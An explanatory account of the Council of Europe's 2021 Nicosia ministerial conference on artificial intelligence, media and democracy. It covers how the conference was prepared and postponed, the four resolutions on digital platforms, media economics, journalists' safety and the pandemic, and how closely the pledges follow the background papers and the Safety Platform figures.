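# The Council of Europe's 2021 Nicosia ministerial conference on artificial intelligence, media and democracy

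## How the conference was prepared and twice postponed, 2019 to May 2021

The ministers responsible for media and information society in the Council of Europe's 47 member states met on 10 and 11 June 2021 for a conference titled "Artificial Intelligence – Intelligent Politics: Challenges and Opportunities for Media and Democracy". Cyprus hosted the conference, which took place mostly online. The ministers adopted four resolutions and a general political text, the Final Declaration, which Cyprus calls the Nicosia Declaration. Agence Europe reported in *Council of Europe sets out priorities on protection of journalists* that the resolutions deal with digital technologies, the safety of journalists, the evolution of media and information, and the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on freedom of expression.

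None of these texts is legally binding. They record what European governments were willing to promise in mid-2021 about online platforms, algorithms and the protection of journalists, while the European Union was drafting binding legislation on some of the same subjects. Enough time has passed to compare the promises with what followed.

### The institutions and the weight of their texts

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union and larger, with 46 members since it expelled Russia in March 2022. Its central treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies in binding judgments.

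Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and pass on information and ideas without interference by public authorities. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves an aim listed in Article 10, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The listed aims include national security, the prevention of crime, the protection of health, and the reputation or rights of others. The Court interprets "necessary" to mean that the restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to it. The Court has also held that states have positive duties under Article 10, including a duty to create a favourable environment for public debate. Both the conditions and the positive duties are relevant to the conference's subjects. A law against false news about a virus has to meet the three conditions, and a government that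 leaves threatened reporters without protection may breach its positive duties.

The Committee of Ministers takes the organisation's decisions. Its members are the foreign ministers, or the deputies who represent them in Strasbourg. It adopts the budget, gives committees their mandates and addresses recommendations to member states. Recommendations are not binding, but they can affect the law indirectly. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 15th meeting (11-12 April 2019)* (2019) records that Jan Kleijssen, then the director in charge of information society matters, stressed to officials that the Court's judgments build on and refer to recommendations on media.

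The Steering Committee on Media and Information Society, or CDMSI, prepares those recommendations. Its members are government representatives, many of them civil servants from culture ministries or staff of media regulators. A Bureau of seven guides its work between plenary meetings. Temporary expert committees under the CDMSI do the detailed drafting, each with a mandate for particular texts.

A conference of specialised ministers, meaning the ministers for a single policy field, is outside this chain. The Committee of Ministers regulates such conferences in its Resolution CM/Res(2011)7. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 14th meeting* (2018) notes that a proposal for one must contain the elements the resolution requires. The Committee of Ministers then decides whether to hold it. The ministers who attend can make political commitments and ask the organisation to take up a subject, but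 they cannot adopt a recommendation, create a treaty obligation or allocate the organisation's money. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 17th meeting (28 April 2020)* (2020) records that the CDMSI's Bureau, which was aware of this limit, asked the secretariat to work out how the Committee of Ministers might later adopt the conference texts as Council of Europe documents.

Ministers for this field had last met in Belgrade in November 2013, where they adopted a political declaration and three resolutions, on internet freedom, the role of the media in the digital age, and the safety of journalists. The Nicosia package took the same form, and journalists' safety was again on the agenda. Between the two conferences, the Committee of Ministers had adopted a recommendation on that subject, CM/Rec(2016)4, and one of the first background papers for Nicosia was about implementing it through national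 action plans.

### Cyprus, artificial intelligence and three draft resolutions

The Bureau endorsed a formal proposal for a new conference, in a long and a short version, on 15 and 16 October 2018. By the CDMSI's plenary at the end of November, the conference had been set for 28 and 29 May 2020 in Nicosia, as the Council of Europe announced in *The Commissioner for Human Rights Dunja Mijatovic at the Steering Committee*. The CDMSI's minutes give no reason for the choice of Cyprus. They first record the Committee of Ministers' decision to hold a conference on freedom of expression, media freedom, AI and related challenges in the Council of Europe's *Report of the 16th meeting (16 October 2019)* (2019), when Kleijssen informed the Bureau of it.

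The minutes also do not record how AI came to lead the programme, but the timing suggests that the theme came from the organisation's wider agenda, because the conference was planned while the Council of Europe was taking up AI elsewhere. In February 2019 the Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes, and that month the Council of Europe and Finland held a large conference on AI in Helsinki. Both candidates for Secretary General had signalled that AI was a priority for them. In September the Committee of Ministers gave CAHAI, an ad hoc committee, a mandate to study whether a general legal framework for AI was feasible.

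A drafting committee under the CDMSI wrote the first texts. It met on 10 April 2019 to discuss three draft resolutions and a title for the conference. The Council of Europe's minutes list four accompanying background papers, on journalists' safety, on the "changing paradigm" in media and information, on AI-driven tools in the media, and on media literacy and community media. Media literacy did not get its own resolution. The drafters preferred the title "Intelligent politics in artificial democracy", and the Bureau supported it, but the title was under discussion again in June. According to the Council of Europe's *16th meeting of Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2019), delegates then expected the event to last a day and a half, with outside participants joining the discussion in the ministerial plenary sessions. The title no longer included "artificial democracy"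 when the organisers announced the first postponement.

The drafting committee held its last meeting on 15 October 2019, and the CDMSI discussed the three resolutions and a draft Final Declaration in December. Its members wanted shorter texts, more explicit language and a clearer focus on action, according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 17th meeting (3-5 December 2019)* (2019). They set a deadline of 8 January 2020 for written comments. The first resolution was then titled "freedom of expression and artificial intelligence". By September 2020 it had become a resolution on freedom of expression and "digital technologies", a broader term that also covers platforms. No resolution title mentioned AI any longer, although the name of the conference still did.

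The new wording matched the name of an expert committee. In April 2019 the secretariat had advised including the content of the ministers' resolutions in the CDMSI's mandate for 2020 and 2021. By December the Committee of Ministers had approved that mandate along with three expert committees: MSI-DIG on freedom of expression and digital technologies, MSI-REF on media reform, and a joint committee on hate speech. Their tasks included recommendations on digital technologies, media governance and election campaigns. Work on several of the ministers' subjects was therefore under way about eighteen months before the ministers met, so a later standard on one of these subjects does not by itself show that the conference produced it.

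On 12 March 2020 the drafts went to an exchange of views in the Committee of Ministers' rapporteur group on human rights (GR-H), which discusses such matters before the full committee does. The meeting was meant to help the CDMSI finish texts that would pass smoothly at the conference, and no decision was due. Belgium and Russia had sent comments. Belgium's met no particular objection, but a broad majority of the delegations present rejected Russia's. Russia was also alone in holding up a separate recommendation on quality journalism. According to the Council of Europe's account, no further objections or proposals followed. The three resolutions had in effect passed diplomatic review fifteen months before the conference, although Russia's objections were on record.

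### Two postponements and a fourth resolution

After the pandemic reached Europe, the organisers moved the conference from 28 and 29 May to 22 and 23 October 2020, citing the health and safety of participants. The Council of Europe's notice still described an in-person meeting at Nicosia's Filoxenia conference centre, with a declaration and three resolutions.

The October date was in doubt almost immediately. When the Bureau met by video on 28 April 2020, experts were reluctant to commit and nobody could predict the travel rules. The Bureau asked for scenarios and called an extraordinary meeting for 27 May, the day the CDMSI had been due to give the texts its final approval in Nicosia.

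At that meeting Sunny Papadimitriou Tofa of the Cypriot interior ministry said that travel restrictions differed from country to country and that there was a high risk of low attendance in October, especially among ministers. Cyprus proposed 10 and 11 June 2021 instead. According to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 18th (extra-ordinary) meeting (27 May 2020)* (2020), the Bureau considered that a physical meeting in October would put the event's success at risk, and that cancellation was not justified because the conference was important and topical. It also held that a fully online or hybrid meeting "did not meet the specific needs of the event".

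The minutes do not specify those needs, but other documents make them fairly clear. One reason the organisers gave for the new date, announced on 1 July in the Council of Europe's *European ministers responsible for Media and Information Society will meet in Nicosia* (2020), was to bring together as many ministers as possible. In September the stated intention was still for as many ministers as possible to attend in person, with some of them presenting the resolutions. There may also have been a procedural worry, because the conference was meant to adopt texts and, on the day the Bureau met, the Committee of Ministers was still discussing how Council of Europe bodies could take decisions online.

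The CDMSI then tacitly approved the proposal to postpone, GR-H agreed to it on 9 June, and the Committee of Ministers endorsed it on 1 July, according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 19th meeting (29 September 2020)* (2020).

The delay also changed what the ministers would adopt. On 28 April the Bureau had discussed the growing number of threats to human rights in governments' handling of the health crisis, and it commissioned a special report on the crisis's effect on freedom of expression. It wanted evidence of how well existing media rules worked under pressure, and examples of good practice. At the same meeting it told the secretariat to turn the findings into an additional ministerial resolution. CDMSI delegates received a questionnaire to answer by 14 June. By late September the secretariat had a draft resolution, which drew on the expert report and on the Secretary General's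 toolkit for governments on media freedom in the health crisis. It had also added the pandemic to the programme and the Final Declaration.

The evidence behind the fourth resolution came from the first months of the pandemic. Some governments found the pace too quick, and at the November plenary CDMSI members asked for more time to answer such questionnaires. In answer to a question from one delegation, the secretariat explained that the report had been written partly with the conference in mind.

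The same plenary, itself held by video, dropped the insistence on a physical conference. Kleijssen said in his opening remarks that circumstances might warrant an online event, and the CDMSI provisionally agreed that it could be online or hybrid. According to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 18th meeting (24-25 November 2020)* (2021), the secretariat was to study how other ministerial conferences had managed; the education ministers had met online on 29 October and the justice ministers on 9 November. Those two meetings were the main change since May. The CDMSI did not formally retract the Bureau's earlier judgement, but after two postponements and with two online conferences to learn from, the case for waiting had become weak.

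### Approval of the texts, May 2021

The CDMSI took its final decisions on the texts at a video meeting from 19 to 21 May 2021, three weeks before the conference. Kleijssen urged members to reach a consensus. They approved the three older resolutions, then revised and approved the pandemic resolution and the Final Declaration. However, the Council of Europe reported in *19th meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2021) that one member state could not support some provisions and might make an interpretative statement once the ministers had adopted the texts. Such a statement would let the state, Russia, allow the texts to pass while recording which parts it did not accept.

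The abridged minutes, which the Council of Europe (2021) issued under the same title on the last day of the meeting, add that the CDMSI lacked a quorum at the end, so it postponed a decision on an organisation's request for observer status. It also agreed to treat the minutes as adopted unless someone reacted by lunchtime on 7 June. Neither version connects the missing quorum with the approval of the conference texts.

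### Format and attendance

The conference opened on 10 June as an online event run from a hotel in Nicosia. President Nicos Anastasiades was its patron and the interior minister, Nicos Nouris, chaired it, according to the Cyprus Press and Information Office's *The Council of Europe and the Republic of Cyprus co-organize the Conference* (2021). The programme included discussions on the subjects of the four resolutions and, on the second day, a round table of ministers.

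Attendance figures differ. In his closing statement, published by the Cyprus Press and Information Office (2021), Nouris cited 45 ministers, vice-ministers and state secretaries and about 370 representatives of international organisations, business, academia, civil society and the media. He said they came from all 47 member states and six observer and other states. ActuIA, a French trade publication on AI, reported 350 participants, including some 40 ministers. The gap may only reflect different ways of counting people who join and leave an online meeting. On either figure, Cyprus avoided the low ministerial turnout it had feared in 2020, although Nouris's 45 includes vice-ministers and state secretaries.

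The organisers planned to broadcast everything live, including the thematic discussions, except the ministerial round table on the second day.

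## What the ministers said and pledged on AI, online platforms and the media, June 2021

Two of the four resolutions deal with AI, online platforms and the media market. The ministers appended them to the Council of Europe's *Final Declaration* (2021), which covers the same subjects more briefly. The resolution on freedom of expression and digital technologies opens with ten numbered paragraphs of analysis. Paragraphs a to j then set out the ministers' positions and commitments, and the last paragraph, k, contains their requests to the Council of Europe.

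### AI between individuals, in newsrooms and in society

The ministers described the effects of AI on freedom of expression at three levels and wanted policymakers to consider the levels separately and together.

Online platforms and social media now shape communication between individuals. Platforms remove, block or filter illegal and harmful posts. They also demote posts, so that fewer people see them, or demonetise them, which cuts off the author's income. The ministers accepted that platforms can do this at scale only with algorithms. But an algorithm may take down too much, so the ministers considered human oversight crucial. They added that this oversight is complex and that the working conditions of the people who do it raise serious concerns.

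The ministers were also concerned that current moderation does not always meet Article 10's requirements of legality, legitimacy and proportionality. Article 10 binds states, so it applies to platforms, as private companies, only indirectly, through the state's duty to protect users' rights. The ministers therefore wanted "firm legal frameworks" and effective complaint mechanisms. They pledged to coordinate their efforts more closely, including through joint standards.

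In newsrooms, software helps journalists with research and writes some news items by itself. Recommender systems select items for each reader using a profile of that reader's presumed preferences and emotions. The ministers objected that these techniques often rely on biased datasets that do not represent the public, especially marginalised groups, so users see less diverse information. They also said that large platforms and search engines have a market advantage over traditional media because they have better access to technology, skills and data, and carry less liability for the content they make available than a newspaper does for what it publishes.

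The ministers saw some benefit to society in personalisation, because it could give people more control over what they read and watch. But they wrote that personalised distribution on social media had left some groups with less diverse information while others dominated public debate. They thought this had helped split the public into groups with contradictory narratives, which worried them because political communication uses the same techniques. The only remedy they named at this point was more diversity among the people who design and program the technology.

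### How much came from the background paper

Much of this analysis comes from the conference's background paper on AI, *Implications of AI-driven tools in the media for freedom of expression*, by Helberger, Eskens and colleagues. The paper dates from March 2019, a month before the drafting committee discussed the first draft resolutions. Silicon Republic's *How Europe is handling robo-journalists in the AI age* described it as a basis for much of the conference discussion as well. Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology in Amsterdam, also chaired MSI-DIG, the expert committee on digital technologies.

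The paper, which is about the news media, also has three levels, but different ones: news production and distribution, the individual news user, and the wider media system and society. Helberger and colleagues discussed platform moderation fairly briefly, warning that automated tools remove lawful posts because they miss context. The ministers put moderation first, and there they probably relied more on the Council of Europe's earlier work on internet intermediaries, which they cited, than on the paper.

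The ministers' statements on newsrooms and their pledges match the paper much more closely. Helberger and colleagues asked policymakers to identify users who are structurally excluded from news, who risk getting a less diverse supply of it, or who give up a disproportionate amount for it, for example in privacy. The ministers listed the same disadvantages in paragraph h, in the same order and almost the same words. The paragraphs on public service media and on small outlets' access to technology also follow the paper's recommendations, as does the request for codes of ethics.

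The ministers, however, went further than their background paper by presenting the fragmentation of the public sphere as established. Helberger and colleagues wrote that AI-driven tools had not so far fragmented it in a statistically significant way, citing studies from 2016 and 2018. They also found little evidence outside the laboratory of "filter bubbles", in which algorithms only show people what they already believe. Their narrower concerns were that people with little interest in politics were far less likely to receive news through social media or search engines, and that personalised systems did not create the shared agenda that newspapers and television news did. The ministers may have had newer evidence by 2021, but they cited none. The paper better supports their point about groups that receive less diverse information than their point about a divided public.

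The ministers also left out some of the researchers' requests. The paper called for benchmarks to measure AI's effect on diversity and a legal framework giving researchers access to company-held data. The ministers promised to support and publish independent research but did not mention access to the data. Helberger raised the issue again at the conference, according to Noorlander's *Conference Report* (2021), the official account of the event.

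### What the states promised, and what they asked of others

In paragraph c, which contains the main promise on platforms, the ministers committed to "reach out actively" to those who design and run systems for creating, moderating and distributing content, and to develop "collaborative and/or co-regulatory approaches". Under co-regulation, companies apply rules themselves within a framework that public authorities set or supervise. The approaches "may include legally binding regulation where appropriate", so a government can keep this promise by passing a platform law or, arguably, by negotiating a voluntary code. The ministers named aims including easy access to legal remedies and independent oversight of moderation, but the wording is ambiguous about whether those aims apply to every approach or only to binding rules.

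In paragraph f, the ministers pledged to create the "necessary regulatory conditions" for automated news to respect freedom of expression, again "where appropriate", so a government that considers its existing law adequate need not act. They were more specific about journalists' rights, which they wrote include access to data for investigations and protection of their own and their sources' data. Helberger and colleagues had treated a right of access to data as an open question.

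The gap between aim and commitment is widest in paragraph i. The ministers said member states need to ensure that all media, including small and local outlets, have ready access to new technology, training data and digital skills. "To this end" they committed to support and publish research, which may be useful to a local newspaper but does not provide software or data. In paragraph h they promised to "focus on developing solutions" that would give marginalised groups more diverse information and more control, but did not say what these might be.

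In paragraph g, the ministers said that public service media should set an example in the responsible use of AI and should have the remit, resources and independence to do so. Governments and parliaments largely control all three, but the ministers stated this only as a general principle and did not commit any funds.

Two other paragraphs place responsibility on companies. In paragraph d the ministers stressed that "all relevant actors" need to assess risks to human rights early in a product's development and follow "human rights by design" and "safety by design", which mean building in protection from the start. They did not promise to make such assessments compulsory. In paragraph j they said that platforms have an "active responsibility" to prevent harm to freedom of expression. Their examples were excessive removal, bias, selective use of sources, and making access to news depend on the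 exploitation of personal data. For details they referred to the Committee of Ministers' 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries, CM/Rec(2018)2. Paragraph j contains no sanction, so enforcement depends on what each state chooses to do under paragraph c. The ministers had also voiced serious concern about moderators' working conditions, but none of the lettered paragraphs addresses them.

The requests in paragraph k are more specific about what to produce. The ministers invited the Council of Europe to develop guidance on how AI tools affect freedom of expression and how to protect it. They also wanted guidelines for codes of ethics, addressed to journalists, editors, platforms and software developers. The codes were to cover human oversight of automated journalism, checks on accuracy and sources, bias in datasets, data protection and exposure to diverse content. The ministers also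 asked the organisation to study how much control users should have over automated newsfeeds and how transparent the feeds must be, support media literacy projects, and report regularly on what had been done to implement the resolution. They set no deadlines and assigned part of the work to the CDMSI and CAHAI.

### The guidance note on content moderation

The CDMSI had adopted more detailed advice on moderation at its May 2021 meeting in the Council of Europe's *Content Moderation* (2021), a non-binding guidance note for states and platforms. According to the Council of Europe's minutes of MSI-DIG, that committee had agreed the draft on 18 March, after revising it to take account of the EU's work on the Digital Services Act, then a proposed law on online platforms.

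The CDMSI placed self-regulation and co-regulation on a scale of state involvement. It considered co-regulation generally more suitable where public policy is at stake, because the state can then ensure more accountability. But a state that involves itself more in companies' decisions also takes on more human rights obligations for them. The first piece of advice was to define the problem. Images of child abuse are evidence of a crime and call for police work as well as removal, whereas other material, such as intimate pictures published without consent, is illegal only because of its context, so a single rule for both is likely to fail.

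According to the note, companies facing strict or vague liability will delete lawful posts to be safe, so a law that makes platforms liable for illegal content they know about has to make clear what counts as knowledge. The CDMSI advised that a notice from a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports a platform treats as more reliable, should not by itself count as knowledge of illegality. It also suggested investigating "trusted de-flaggers", who could ask platforms to correct wrongful removals.

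Users should learn the precise basis for a removal and have access to a court and to faster forms of dispute resolution. Platforms should publish enough data for independent audits and preserve the content they restrict, along with the reasons. The CDMSI warned that the speed and number of deletions do not necessarily show that a policy works. It also asked for attention to moderators' labour rights and mental health, particularly where companies outsource the work to countries with weaker labour law. The note covers much of what the ministers left open in paragraph c, although their resolution does not refer to it.

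### Lost advertising, local news and responsibility for content

The second resolution, on the changing media and information environment, begins with the economics of news. Search and social media platforms have become central to online advertising, which used to pay for much journalism. Media companies have responded by merging and cutting costs, and they employ fewer journalists. Some places, especially rural or poorer ones, have lost all credible local news, so nobody keeps watch on the local council. The ministers called this loss "media desertification". Platforms select items more for their potential to spread than for their accuracy.

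The background paper for this theme was *Media Freedom, Regulation and Trust* (2020) by Damian Tambini, a media policy scholar at the London School of Economics. It cited a 2018 Reuters Institute survey in which 44 per cent of respondents trusted the news in general, 34 per cent trusted news they found through search engines, and 23 per cent trusted news on social media. Some of the resolution's wording is very close to Tambini's, though he wrote that "many" online sources lack the accountability structures of mainstream media and the ministers wrote "some". It is unclear who borrowed from whom, because drafts of the resolution were circulating before the paper came out in February 2020.

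Tambini was mainly concerned that hasty reform might do more damage than the problems it addressed. New arrangements between governments and platforms could give politicians hidden influence over the media. He wanted the Council of Europe to set standards for assessing the impact of new media laws, and the ministers took this up in request III, asking for a tool that states could use to check the human rights effects of their media regulation. They also acknowledged the risk of a chilling effect on speech. In paragraph d they pledged to address disinformation by supporting independent and diverse media that follow journalistic ethics, and they did not propose penalties for false content.

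The promise in paragraph e is the easiest for an outsider to check. The ministers committed to review their rules on media and information, including those on electoral communication and campaign coverage, and to revise them "where necessary". A government may decide that no revision is necessary, but it still has to carry out the review.

By contrast, in paragraph g the ministers committed only to work with others on "our future approaches" to three contested subjects: the online distribution of news, responsibility for online content, and the priority that platforms should give to public interest content, including that of public broadcasters. They had just criticised platforms that host content "without taking responsibility for it", but they left open whether such platforms should become liable and asked the Council of Europe to review its standards on the question. They made no promise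 in this resolution to make up for lost advertising income, whether through subsidies, a levy or payments from platforms to publishers. They asked for analysis and exchanges of information on local news. Some governments were already doing more. Noorlander records that the session on this theme discussed a Flemish recovery plan for the media, with an online hub and tools for detecting misinformation.

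### Elections and manipulation

The ministers addressed elections in the second resolution and the Final Declaration. In the resolution they warned that voter manipulation, including by foreign actors, could endanger democracy. They asked for guidance on online campaigning that would apply the same principles of fairness, transparency and equal opportunity on every platform, along with data protection rules. In his legal summary, *Ministerial Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Media and Democracy* (2021), McGonagle listed this among the resolution's noteworthy points, with responsibility for online content and media literacy.

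Paragraph 12 of the declaration is the strongest passage on platforms in the package. In it, the ministers committed to creating the conditions, "including legal frameworks", needed to protect freedom of expression in content moderation, and to tackling online electoral communication so that elections are fair. The reference to legal frameworks is firmer than anything in paragraph c of the resolution, but the next sentence of the declaration weakens it, since the measures "may include" co-regulation and binding national or international rules "where appropriate".

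The declaration describes the problem of manipulation more than it commits the ministers to addressing it. The ministers observed that profiling and micro-targeting (tailoring messages to narrow groups or individuals) had radically changed how people form opinions and vote. They also worried that malicious actors might abuse digital tools' capacity to "simulate human traits". But they did not propose to restrict micro-targeting, label machine-made content or require advertisers to identify themselves.

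### What the speakers proposed

Most of the speeches on AI came on 10 June, three weeks after the CDMSI had approved the texts. If a speaker's proposal also appears in the texts, it is therefore unlikely to be there because of the speech.

Irene Khan, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, made the most far-reaching proposal, which was that governments should stop impermissible uses of AI, through moratoriums or complete bans if necessary. She also warned that mass surveillance by biometric and emotion recognition can deter people from protest or dissent. The ministers' texts contain no ban or moratorium, and the two resolutions on AI and the media do not mention biometric surveillance. Her other recommendations, to build human rights norms into AI and to make its governing principles transparent, have rough equivalents in paragraph d and the passages on transparency.

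Ministers and officials from Belgium, Austria, Estonia and Italy responded to her. According to Noorlander, they welcomed regulation but warned that too much could harm freedom of expression, particularly for small companies. They agreed that governments cannot regulate every detail of how AI operates, but that its underlying principles need to be regulated and transparent. The adopted texts reflect the same caution in their repeated use of "where appropriate".

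Dunja Mijatović, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, was more concerned about too little control. In her speech in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence*, she said that social media companies can shape public debate "with little accountability, if any". She wanted clear and predictable legal rules for all moderation practices, and effective remedies against all decisions about users' content. The ministers adopted the general idea by referring to legal frameworks, complaints and oversight, but they did not guarantee that every decision could be challenged. She also asked what happens when a company based outside Europe harms people in Europe, a question the ministers did not answer.

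Joe McNamee, a member of MSI-DIG, presented the guidance note. He drew on past experience to list what makes self-regulation and co-regulation more likely to work: transparent administration, a range of expert participants, clear benchmarks, mandatory public reporting, complaints procedures open to third parties, independent audits and an independent regulator. The ministers' texts include transparency, complaints and independent oversight, but do not require benchmarks, public reporting or audits of platforms. A government would have to consult the note for those. Maria Donde of the British regulator Ofcom, who chaired the expert committee on media reform, added that self-regulation stops working once an industry loses its incentive to take part. She asked for political leadership on what media regulation should ultimately achieve.

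Gregor Strojin, who chaired CAHAI, told the conference that his committee's feasibility study had found a clear need to regulate AI. He favoured a set of complementary instruments, some binding and some not, from the Council of Europe, the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. CAHAI was also developing a method for assessing AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In PACE's *Discours lors de la Conférence des ministres responsables des médias* (2021), Rik Daems, president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), recalled that the Assembly had called for a legally binding instrument covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. The media ministers did not endorse such a treaty. They mentioned CAHAI's work in paragraph k and, in the declaration, invited the Council of Europe to develop "binding and non-binding documents" on freedom of expression where appropriate. They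 went no further because the foreign ministers had already decided in May to give priority to a legal framework for AI.

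## What the ministers pledged on journalists' safety and the pandemic, and what Russia rejected

The other two resolutions deal with the safety of journalists and with freedom of expression during the pandemic. They focus mainly on the conduct of governments, including the ministers' own, and less on technology companies. Russia allowed both to be adopted but dissociated itself from them.

### The diagnosis and its figures

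The ministers opened the safety resolution by saying that the loss of advertising to platforms had left journalists more vulnerable and worsened their working conditions. They then listed the dangers journalists face, including threats, arbitrary surveillance, detention, torture, murder and SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which powerful people bring to silence or exhaust a critic. They also criticised politicians who run smear campaigns against reporters, and authorities that are slow to condemn an attack, because silence makes further attacks more likely.

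Most of the figures came from the Safety Platform, a Council of Europe website launched in 2015. Fourteen partner organisations, including journalists' unions and press freedom groups, publish alerts there, and the government concerned is supposed to reply. In the resolution, the ministers said the Platform had recorded 27 murders in member states since 2015, 22 of them unsolved, and that recorded threats were doubling every year. They put the worldwide rate of impunity for killings of journalists at around 90 per cent.

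According to Noorlander, Ricardo Gutiérrez, general secretary of the European Federation of Journalists, gave higher figures at the conference, with 33 journalists killed in six years and 38 cases of impunity. The first figure probably differs from the ministers' because the deaths were counted at different dates. Noorlander's background paper on journalists' safety, written for the conference, gives an earlier count of 24, and most of its Platform figures date from the end of 2018. IViR's *The Council of Europe and the Safety of Journalists* (2020), an information sheet from April 2020, gives 26, and the partner organisations' annual report, the Council of Europe's *Wanted! Real action for media freedom in Europe* (2021), gives 30. When the partners launched that report in April 2021, Gutiérrez already spoke of 31, according to the IFJ, the international federation of journalists' unions.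 The ministers' 27 therefore looks like a figure from 2020 that nobody updated.

The figures for impunity are harder to reconcile. At the end of 2020 the partners listed 24 active cases concerning 38 journalists, so Gutiérrez's 38 is evidently the number of journalists. But only seven of the 38 had died since 2015. Fourteen were Serbian and Albanian journalists killed or abducted by unknown perpetrators in Kosovo between 1998 and 2005. In April 2020 the list had 22 cases, which is also the number of murders the ministers called "unsolved". The ministers may therefore have mistaken the Platform's whole list of impunity cases, most of them older, for the unsolved cases among the 27 recent murders. If so, their statement is wrong, although their underlying complaint about impunity is fair, since the partners reported that no case on the list was closed in 2020.

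The claim that threats double every year also looks exaggerated. Alerts about harassment and intimidation rose from 18 in 2016 to 70 in 2020, but doubling every year would have brought them to 288. Alerts about online harassment did double between 2019 and 2020, but only to 16.

### The recommendation that states had not carried out

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2016)4* (2016), adopted by the Committee of Ministers, gave governments detailed advice on protecting journalists. Five years later, the ministers wrote that their own governments' implementation of it had "proved insufficient and/or ineffective" and that the situation had got worse as a result.

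The advice has four parts, which the Council of Europe calls pillars:

- Prevention means having laws that protect sources, whistle-blowers and access to information. Independent bodies should review those laws regularly, along with laws on terrorism and defamation that could be used against reporters.
- Protection covers police protection, hotlines and evacuation to a safe place. Officials should condemn attacks and should not themselves denigrate journalists.
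- Prosecution requires prompt and independent investigations that look for the instigators of a crime as well as the people who carried it out.
- Promotion means translating the recommendation, teaching it in journalism schools and working with civil society.

The recommendation also covers "other media actors", people who do journalistic work or act as public watchdogs without being professional journalists. The Committee of Ministers urged states to cooperate "wholeheartedly" with the Safety Platform. The CDMSI added an implementation strategy in 2018, and the Council of Europe published a guide with about 60 pages of good practice in 2020.

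### The pledges

In paragraph d, the ministers committed to drawing up national action plans on the safety of journalists, with "adequate resources" and priorities based on urgency. They called for political leadership, coordination between authorities, and the involvement of journalists and civil society at all stages.

Much of this follows Noorlander's background paper, and part of the resolution's call for urgent action repeats it almost word for word. But Noorlander had also asked for measurable steps with deadlines. To set up a helpline, for example, officials would agree who runs it, settle the budget and scope, commission it and open it, with a date for each step. "To end violence against journalists" would be too vague to count as an action point. The ministers left out the deadlines and indicators. They also set no date by which a plan had to exist, so a government could go for years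 without one and say it was still working on it.

The pledges on impunity, in paragraph f, are more specific. The ministers promised early warning mechanisms and threat assessments, prompt and effective investigations, and practical measures to stem impunity. They also promised to treat attacks on journalists as a separate category of crime or as an aggravating circumstance that leads to heavier penalties. This promise goes beyond the 2016 guidelines, in which the Committee of Ministers asked for heavier penalties only for officials who obstruct justice in such cases. Compliance is also easy to check, because a state whose criminal law has no such rule would have to add one.

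The Shift News, a Maltese news site, measured Malta's government, which the minister Carmelo Abela had represented at the conference, against these promises. By then, 44 months after a car bomb killed the investigative journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, a court had sentenced only one man, who had confessed to his part. The site's most pressing question was how the governing party, whose online groups it accused of fomenting attacks on journalists, would meet the resolution's standards.

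In paragraph e the ministers resolved to address the specific risks that women journalists face, including online, as part of the national plans. They cited reports that gender-based online attacks affect two-thirds of women journalists. The same paragraph covers abuse on grounds such as race, religion and sexual orientation. In paragraph i they pledged to condemn any attack on journalists or their families "swiftly and decisively", whether at home or in another member state. This requires no money or legislation, but it may require a government to criticise an ally or its own supporters.

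The ministers also asked the Council of Europe for guidance on drafting action plans, research into the reasons for impunity, and a comprehensive Europe-wide campaign to promote journalists' safety, with support for national campaigns. They mentioned SLAPPs as a danger but made no pledge about them, although the Platform's partners had called in April for a separate recommendation on such lawsuits.

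### Sweden, the Netherlands and Serbia

On the second day, speakers from three countries described their experience. Sweden's plan, adopted in 2018, covers journalists, elected representatives and artists, and gives each authority its own tasks. Specialist police units investigate hate crimes and crimes against democracy, the police offer personal protection to threatened journalists, and Linnaeus University advises newsrooms and freelancers. Filippa Arvas Olsson of the Swedish culture ministry attributed the plan's success to broad consultation and political leadership, but said journalists still had little trust in the justice system.

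The Dutch programme, PersVeilig ("Press Safe"), is an agreement between the journalists' union, the association of editors-in-chief, the police and the public prosecutor's office. Police and prosecutors give priority to violence and threats against journalists, and prosecutors routinely seek heavier sentences. The programme also offers safety training and a hotline, and some threatened journalists have had panic buttons installed at home. Its project manager, Peter ter Velde, reported that aggression against journalists had increased over the previous two years. Most of the programme's measures deal with what happens after a threat, and those two years included the protests against lockdowns, so the increase does not show that the programme failed. It does suggest that even a well-run plan may not reduce attacks quickly.

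In Serbia, cooperation between journalists and the government broke down. Journalists' and media associations signed an agreement with the prosecutors and the interior ministry in 2016, which included quick ways to report threats. In 2020 the government adopted a media strategy with an action plan and set up two working groups to monitor it. Then, according to Marija Babić of the Independent Journalists' Association of Serbia, the government refused to condemn a smear campaign against an investigative news outlet, and the associations left the government-led working group. They now provide legal aid themselves and are looking for other partners, such as the ombudsman. Serbia had the agreement, plan and committees that the ministers recommend, but the journalists no longer trusted the process without the public condemnation promised in paragraph i.

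### Old commitments and new ones

Gutiérrez told the conference he wanted states to fulfil their existing commitments, above all the 2016 recommendation, rather than make new ones. Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, also urged states to apply existing standards and criticised how poorly they implemented the Court's judgments. The Council of Europe's Secretary General had given some support to that criticism in February, in *Safety of journalists* (2021). The Committee of Ministers was then still supervising the execution of 91 freedom of expression cases, and some of the judgments dated from the early 2000s.

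Four of the Platform's partner organisations presented further evidence that governments had answered fewer than half of the alerts in writing, that three states were not cooperating, and that only three alerts from 2020 had led to a swift remedy. The annual report lists the three states as Azerbaijan, Russia and Turkey. It also shows that the partners published 201 alerts in 2020, the most in any year so far, and that governments replied to 42 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent in 2019.

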